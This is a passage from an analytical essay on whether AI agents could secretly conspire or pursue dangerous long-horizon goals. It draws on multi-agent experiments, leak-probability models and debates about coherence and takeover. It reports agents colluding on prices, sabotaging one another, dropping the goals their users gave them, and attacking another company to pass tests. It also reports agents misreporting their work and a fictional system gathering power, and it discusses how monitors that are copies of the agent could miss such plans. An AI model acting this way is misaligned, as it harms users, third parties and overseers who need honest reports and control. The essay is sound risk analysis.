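Hagen's second objection is that Grimes counted too many conspirators. To test the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for the programme at its peak, but Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough. With the lowest p, 300 people would have only a 6 per cent chance of exposure in 50 years. But Grimes also counted whole organisations when he estimated p. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 people at the agency behind PRISM knew enough to expose it, p for that case would be 30 times as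 high, and the chance of exposure for the 300 would rise to about 84 per cent. A fair calculation has to count people the same way when estimating p and when applying it, and nobody has good figures for that.

It seems that one leak is not always enough to expose or stop a conspiracy. Several insiders had revealed parts of American surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but he brought documents that proved it. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to stop the Tuskegee study before a newspaper story ended it, and doctors had been publishing its results in medical journals all along. A conspiracy can also reach its goal before anyone exposes it.

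Under the original paper's formula, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers complained about the mathematics, and Grimes published a *Correction* (2016). The correction did not change the results for a constant number of conspirators, including those in the table.

Some frauds last a long time. Jaspers mentions a price cartel among European truck makers that ran for 14 years. The New York financier Bernard Madoff, helped by a small group of employees, paid old investors with new investors' money from at least the early 1990s until 2008. An outside analyst repeatedly warned regulators, but the scheme collapsed only when investors tried to withdraw more money than Madoff had. Such a fraud fits the model well enough, since even with the highest p, ten people would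 have only about a 4 per cent chance of a leak in 16 years.

Both schemes mostly repeated the same few steps, and neither had to build anything as complicated as a dictionary or a bridge. Secret projects that complicated have usually been backed by a government. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know its purpose. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed secrets to the Soviet Union, but that did not stop the project, which had the government's money, records and inspectors.

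### Partners who think alike

A human conspirator has to find people with the same aim, but an AI agent may already be working beside several copies of itself. Copies of a model share the same training, so if one would join a scheme in a certain situation, the others probably would too, without discussing it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike AI agents can be. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents with no guidance on subject matter called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

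Grimes's assumption that people leak independently does not hold for agents this similar. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a scheme to a person. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 0.004 per cent. If they all react identically, it is 99 per cent. Real agents fall somewhere between, because their context windows contain different histories. The similarity could also help people, since if a model reliably reports such schemes, every copy of it would do so.

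In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that agents could go wrong together without sharing any long-term goal. Something they all read, such as a file in a company's code, might set off the same bad behaviour in each. He recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

But agents that act alike don't necessarily work well together. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

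Agents also had trouble when they were free to talk. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a fantasy game. Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes but combined few of them into the finished program. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

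In a further test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. With most models, groups did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, though groups using Mythos 5 did so about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of people make the same mistake because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

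### Fixing prices

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. The agents cooperated much more readily when they sold the same goods.

In a simple market, five sellers pay 10 for each item, and 100 buyers choose the cheapest. If all five charge 15, each sells 20 items and earns 100. A seller who cuts the price to 14.99 gets every buyer and earns 499, so in a single round everyone has a reason to undercut the others, and prices should fall towards 10. Over many rounds, undercutting can start a price war. If that wiped out all later profits, the seller who undercut would earn 499 in total, while keeping the price at 15 would earn 100 a round, or 500 after five rounds.

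When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Nobody had told the agents to fix prices or approved it, but they did so because it served their assigned goal. Their behavior doesn't require a goal that nobody gave them. Human sellers also learn to match prices without talking, and the experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents are more inclined to collude than people.

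The agents also did not always cooperate when doing so would have earned them higher rewards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, agents that could talk to each other all started betraying at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

### Agreement without instructions

A group with no leader also needs a way to agree on one course of action. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tests whether agents can do this when they have no reason to prefer any option. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026.

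Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions, chosen at random. The software then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the instructions did not mention agreeing or following the majority. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first opinion followed the same formula:

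P = ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1)

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

If 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, the next agent chooses that opinion 55 per cent of the time, so the lead tends to shrink. With a β of 3, it does so 77 per cent of the time, so the lead grows. The change from shrinking to growing happens at a β of 1.

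Complete agreement needs a stronger pull. Even when nearly everyone agrees, each agent still has about an e^(−2β) chance of picking the other opinion. A group of N agents therefore averages fewer than one dissenter only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models β fell as the group grew, so their agents could agree only up to a certain group size. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still passed the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents split up whenever they failed to agree, until the groups were small enough to stay together.

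De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people that informal human groups are thought to reach. The comparison is loose, because human groups depend on relationships that last for years, while the agents only looked at a list of opinions. Following the majority when choosing between two meaningless options is also much easier than planning a project. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that this doesn't show agents can work together on complex tasks. He also warns that agents that behave well individually could settle on something harmful just by conforming.

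### Conflicting orders

In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work. Similar training did not make them cooperate, because each was trying to carry out its own instructions.

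The outcome after four hours depended on the model, each of which was run 120 times. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or reached no resolution, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers gave up the goals their users had given them. The agents had replaced three assigned goals with an outcome they negotiated themselves. One agent had also looked for a speed test that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

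Anderson expects groups that form without permission to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a modest goal can usually reach it alone. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test began cooperating through a shared channel that nobody had planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of them later attacked another company, apparently just to get passing scores on their test.

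A scheme that took months would be harder for agents to hide than for people in one respect. Madoff could keep his plan in his head, but an agent would have to leave notes for its later sessions, and anyone who found them could read the plan. Copies that think alike could do without some of these notes, because a new session might arrive at the same intention by itself, but it couldn't tell from that alone which steps earlier sessions had finished.

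This helps people only if somebody reads the notes, and a monitor that is a copy of the agent may see nothing wrong with the plan.

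## Does limited coherence make an AI system unlikely to pursue a dangerous goal?

People who fear advanced AI often picture a system that works for years towards a goal its makers never intended. An agent that spends most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale, as one did in the AI Village, seems an unlikely threat. Written out as an argument, this doubt has three premises:

1. AI agents have limited coherence over time, and future ones will too.
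2. Only an individual agent that is coherent over time can reach a long-horizon goal.
3. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goal conflicts with what people want, can cause a catastrophe only by reaching a long-horizon goal.

If all three premises are true, a misaligned AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Sohl-Dickstein's survey

The best-known argument that limited coherence makes an AI system unlikely to pursue a dangerous goal is Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post, which responds to a familiar story about AI. In this story, developers build machines as intelligent as people, and then far more intelligent ones. The later machines are extremely good at achieving any goal, so even a slightly wrong one leads to disaster. In the usual example, a paperclip manufacturer tells an AI system to maximise production, and the system overthrows governments to cover the planet in factories.

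Sohl-Dickstein thought this story assumes that a very intelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning far more coherent than any person or institution. Human behaviour gave him little reason to expect this. He proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 volunteers. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people, one of whom had also made a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the volunteers his theory, and he asked each rater about only one of the two qualities, so that nobody could adjust one ranking to fit the other.

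The entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, both among living creatures and within the separate groups of organisations and AI models. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry less about a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal, and expected AI failures to look more like industrial accidents or misinformation.

He called the survey a pilot and listed several ways it could mislead. The pattern might break down above some level of intelligence, if very intelligent entities use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. He thought people may do this when they start organisations with a mission. He would take it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together in AI systems. The raters may also have mistaken behaviour they didn't understand for incoherence. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but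 seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if an organisation's rules do make it more coherent than its members, developers should perhaps work more on frameworks that let many models work together, and less on making single models more powerful. This suggestion weakens his conclusion, because if rules can make up for incoherent members in a company, they may do the same for a group of AI agents.

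### Problems with the rankings

The way the volunteers chose the entries could also explain some of the pattern. One commenter pointed out that an organisation probably needs either intelligence or coherence to become well known. Suppose that the two qualities are unrelated among 100 organisations, so that 25 have both, 25 are only intelligent, 25 are only coherent and 25 have neither. If the last 25 never become known, a volunteer will choose from the other 75. Of these, half of the 50 intelligent organisations are coherent, compared with all 25 of the less intelligent ones. Intelligence would then seem to reduce coherence, even though the two are unrelated among the original 100.

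That can't explain the results for animals and plants, which don't need to be coherent to get onto a list. For them, the raters may have taken "coherent" to mean "easy to describe". The same commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water. The tree won't pull the lever however dry it gets, so it isn't very good at pursuing water, but its behaviour is simpler to describe than a rat's.

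More intelligent creatures also have more ways to go wrong. A person who leaves a window open while the heating is on looks muddled, but a thermostat that heats the same room all day does not, because it could never have closed the window.

The intelligence rankings are also odd. A reader noticed that only two of the five raters had put GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, above an oak tree. With so few raters, the survey is weak evidence about the animals and models on the list, and weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

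### Does one agent have to be coherent?

People do not need to be individually coherent to reach a long-term goal. Most editors of the Oxford English Dictionary did not see it finished, and most of its volunteers had no long-term plan for it. More generally, according to one forum reply to the argument from incoherence, people and organisations have conflicting drives and often act against their own goals, but still largely act as if their goals were unified.

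AI agents of limited coherence also seem able to complete long projects when people support the goal. The agents that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of the project until they had a shared graph of theorems to keep track of it. Some forum writers conclude that coherence is a requirement of tasks rather than of minds. A complicated task requires many actions directed at one result, but the system directing them could be a model together with its notes, its tests and other models.

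If that is right, a researcher who examines only the model may miss a goal that the larger system is pursuing. One sceptic about coherent AI accepted this but thought it might be good news, because many accounts of the danger assume that the goal is inside the model. A project's notes may be easier to interpret than a model's parameters, though this helps only if the notes are honest and someone reads them.

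In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works out how much coherence an agent would need for "going rogue", by which he means seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. The agent would have to make plans, including plans that involve taking power, and act on them. It would also need what he calls "adequate execution coherence", so that it carries out the plan it has chosen instead of abandoning it for something else. Finally, it would have to care about results far enough ahead that it has time to gain the power and use it.

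"Adequate" is a much lower standard than "supercoherent". A burglar only has to keep to a plan until the burglary, and may be bad with money and unable to finish a novel. Carlsmith also applies his conditions to an agent as a whole. He thinks building agents out of separate parts might make them safer, but if the combination plans and acts like a dangerous agent, it counts as one.

The scenario *AI 2027* describes how an AI system with limited coherence might still pursue a dangerous goal. Its most dangerous system has many conflicting drives and can't work out which are its real goals. So it puts the question off and designs a successor whose only aim is to keep the older system safe and gather power for it. This is what Bratman calls a partial plan, one that leaves the details for later. The scenario is fiction, but it illustrates how an agent could act consistently without having consistent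 values, because power is useful for nearly anything it might later decide it wants.

### Does a catastrophe need a long plan?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls a comment by the writer Gwern a sufficient refutation of Sohl-Dickstein's post. Gwern argues that the post depends on a hidden assumption that one agent can harm another only if it is the more coherent of the two. He thinks this is obviously false, and rewrites the post from the point of view of amoebas.

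In his version, the amoebas wrongly conclude that human beings are too much of a hot mess to be a serious threat to them. People kill amoebas all the time with soap and bleach, often without knowing it. A thermostat's coherence doesn't protect it from being knocked off the wall. Sohl-Dickstein's raters put the US Congress near the bottom of the organisations they rated for coherence, yet it still passes laws that everyone in the country has to obey.

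Great harm to a weaker party can be a side effect of many short, ordinary tasks, so it doesn't require a long-horizon goal, or even a goal that concerns the victim. For example, wiping a kitchen counter takes five minutes and can kill any ants on it.

The same discussion of the "Hot Mess" paper contains a related argument about ants. If a much more capable creature settles beside an anthill and has any opinions about how the place should look, the ants' preferences won't matter for long. Its activities don't have to serve a single goal. People who build a road, a shed and a tennis court for unrelated reasons can destroy a colony as thoroughly as people who set out to destroy it.

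Gwern asks how fast incoherence would have to grow to cancel out growing power. Sohl-Dickstein's formula, which multiplies total capability by the share applied coherently, gives a rough answer. If a system's total capability rises tenfold while the coherent share falls from 50 to 20 per cent, its effective capability still rises fourfold. The share would have to fall to 5 per cent to cancel out the growth. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the formula can't settle the question, but it shows that a fall in coherence isn't reassuring by itself.

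Gwern also compares powerful agents to a growing insurance company. If each policy costs the insurer 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, then 100 independent policies cost 100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. For 10,000 policies, the average total is 10 million and the standard deviation is 100,000. The standard deviation has fallen from 10 per cent of the total to 1 per cent, but it is ten times as large in money. Similarly, a powerful agent's worst mistakes could do more damage than a weak agent's even if they became rarer.

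His argument depends on a large gap in power, and the gap between people and amoebas is far larger than the gap between people and present AI agents. An agent that accidentally wipes a company's database causes serious harm, but the company can usually restore the data. So the premise that a catastrophe needs a long plan is probably close to true for today's agents, but it becomes less plausible as agents gain abilities and control more equipment. Smaller harms already happen without long plans. The agents in OpenAI's test that attacked another company apparently did so just to get passing scores.

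### Will AI agents stay incoherent?

Even if today's agents are incoherent, the argument that incoherence makes AI systems unlikely to pursue dangerous goals also requires future agents to be incoherent. One reply to Sohl-Dickstein suggests taking the classic arguments about AI risk and replacing "intelligence" with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. The arguments then still work. Companies train agents to get things done, which rewards both qualities, and customers won't keep paying for an intelligent agent that abandons their projects.

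Evidence from the past two years mostly supports this reply. The time horizons METR measures are growing quickly, and newer models are better at keeping to a goal under direct pressure. Carlsmith points out that developers are already aiming for execution coherence, because a good assistant or employee needs it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways agents could be pushed towards coherence. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and correct them. Its makers may correct them, by design or by selecting the agents that succeed. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

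Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for the AI Impacts project, gives the example of an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $1 a week more than at the start, but can't attend the morning classes or go during the day. The assistant wanted a membership, a better membership and to save money, but it weighted these aims differently each time it chose. Both the assistant and its owner have a reason to fix this inconsistency.

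Grace's opponents reply that an agent with consistent preferences could behave in any way at all. A creature that twitches on the ground might want exactly that series of twitches, and its preferences would be perfectly consistent. Grace accepts that this is possible but thinks a real agent is unlikely to end up that way. An agent that starts with muddled preferences about money or finished tasks will probably end up with more consistent preferences about the same things. It will also waste less effort, as a company does when it stops hiring new chief executives who reverse every policy.

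Grace's argument is mainly about consistent preferences rather than coherence over time. The two are connected because both kinds of incoherence waste effort. An agent that works for something one week and against it the next gets less done than one that does either consistently. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. Developers, however, can redesign software much faster than evolution changes people.

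Some forum writers doubt that greater ability brings coherence at all. People seem to pursue the two in different ways. Those who want more power to act try to earn money, learn skills and make influential friends, while those who want to resolve their inner conflicts may take a long holiday to think about what they want, and some spend their lives on this without achieving anything else. Training also gives a model a huge tangle of habits long before it can examine them. Language models can imitate many different characters, and users have often talked them out of the behaviour their makers intended.

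AI agents could become steadily better at finishing assigned tasks without acquiring a lasting goal of their own. One writer argues that models already work this way, trying to complete each instruction but not looking for more tasks or trying to persuade anyone to provide them. Another disagrees, citing experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instruction-following alone couldn't fully explain the models' choices, which also reflected preferences about what would happen after the current task.

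An agent that can keep to a user's goal for a month can probably keep to another goal for a month, so coherence on assigned work is enough to undermine the forecast that AI systems will have limited coherence. It doesn't show that the agent will have a dangerous goal. Hägele and colleagues, whose study of varying errors is the main experimental support for the hot mess theory, write that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals that developers trained for "remains a problem".

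### Careless agents and difficult plans

The quality of agents' work gives sceptics about AI risk a better argument. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes agents that overstate their results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They do this mostly on large tasks and on work that is hard to check.

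A reader of the post asked why the same carelessness wouldn't ruin any complicated plan to seize power. The reader drew a comparison to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. She was good enough at looking successful to deceive people for years, but her product never worked.

The answer depends on why agents do careless work. If they can't do better, their own schemes will fail in the same way. If they could do better but are only trying to look good to whoever grades them, they might work much harder on a goal of their own. According to the reply to the reader, present agents are somewhere between the two, and agents that could design, manufacture and run a robot army without help would no longer be careless in the relevant sense.

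The reader answered that equipping an army involves many decisions that nobody can check quickly, such as which supplier to trust, and that other AI systems would be trying to cheat the buyer. Agents that can't handle such decisions wouldn't be running everything. The evidence supports the reader for now, because current agents are weakest at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. But that weakness is shrinking, and it would have less effect on a plan made mostly of steps that an agent can check, such as breaking into computers.

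Institutions also need their members to follow and enforce the rules, because a group in which every member ignored them would achieve very little. The Forest Service had inspectors, and the user who wrote standing orders for an AI agent had to keep enforcing them. Agents with a goal that nobody gave them would have to enforce their own rules and hide that they were doing so.

A complex mind can also get stuck. One forum writer imagines an AI system that gives most of its attention to the part that designs tiny machines. That part becomes obsessed with theoretical details, and the other parts can't take control back. The writer expects that problems like this would probably make the first superintelligent system fail at something as complicated as taking over the world.

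But the same writer doubts that this helps much, because many developers will keep trying. If each new system independently has a 5 per cent chance of being coherent enough, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 systems will be (1 − 0.95^50). In practice the chances would not be independent, since developers use similar methods, and a coherent system need not have a harmful goal. Still, people can't rely for long on every system being too incoherent to pursue a dangerous goal.

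Sohl-Dickstein adds that incoherence should come as less of a surprise than a coherent bad goal. A coherent agent with a bad goal might cooperate until its interests and people's diverge, while an incoherent one makes visible mistakes throughout development, which gives people time to respond. But seeing the mistakes also lets developers train them away, and gives them a reason to, so early failures are weaker evidence about later systems. A capable agent could also pretend to be less coherent than it is, so poor performance doesn't prove that it is safe.

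### What is left of the argument

Despite these objections, an AI agent that easily loses track of what it is doing is unlikely to carry out a long and complicated plan that nobody assigned, as long as people control its notes and computing resources, check its work, and can still stop it. This narrower claim applies fairly well to today's agents. It is much less reassuring about agents that keep their own records unobserved, or that become so powerful that their side effects are dangerous, and it offers no reassurance about harmful acts that take only an afternoon.

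Gwern similarly grants that an incoherent agent may be less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. He adds that nobody knows how much less, and that existing estimates of AI systems' power may already account for their incoherence. For example, an agent that often loses track of its task has a shorter time horizon, so starting from that figure and then subtracting something for incoherence counts the same weakness twice.

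Whether an agent does harm also depends on more than its coherence. Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and take about $10 million, with a 50% chance of success. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants money that she could spend only in hiding, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Most employees who could keep to such a plan for a month never make one. Companies rely on their employees' values and on locks and audits to prevent theft, and would be unwise to rely on employees being too forgetful to carry it out.

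People can still take advantage of agents' limited coherence by choosing which jobs to give them. Carlsmith finds no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the indefinite future, and thinks many useful jobs, including some that help control other AI systems, need no long-term aims. An agent that looks for hidden weaknesses in a program, or judges whether another agent's next action is suspicious, can finish in minutes and start afresh. But some customers will want an agent that helps a company grow over the next five years, and that agent will need to remember what it is trying to do.
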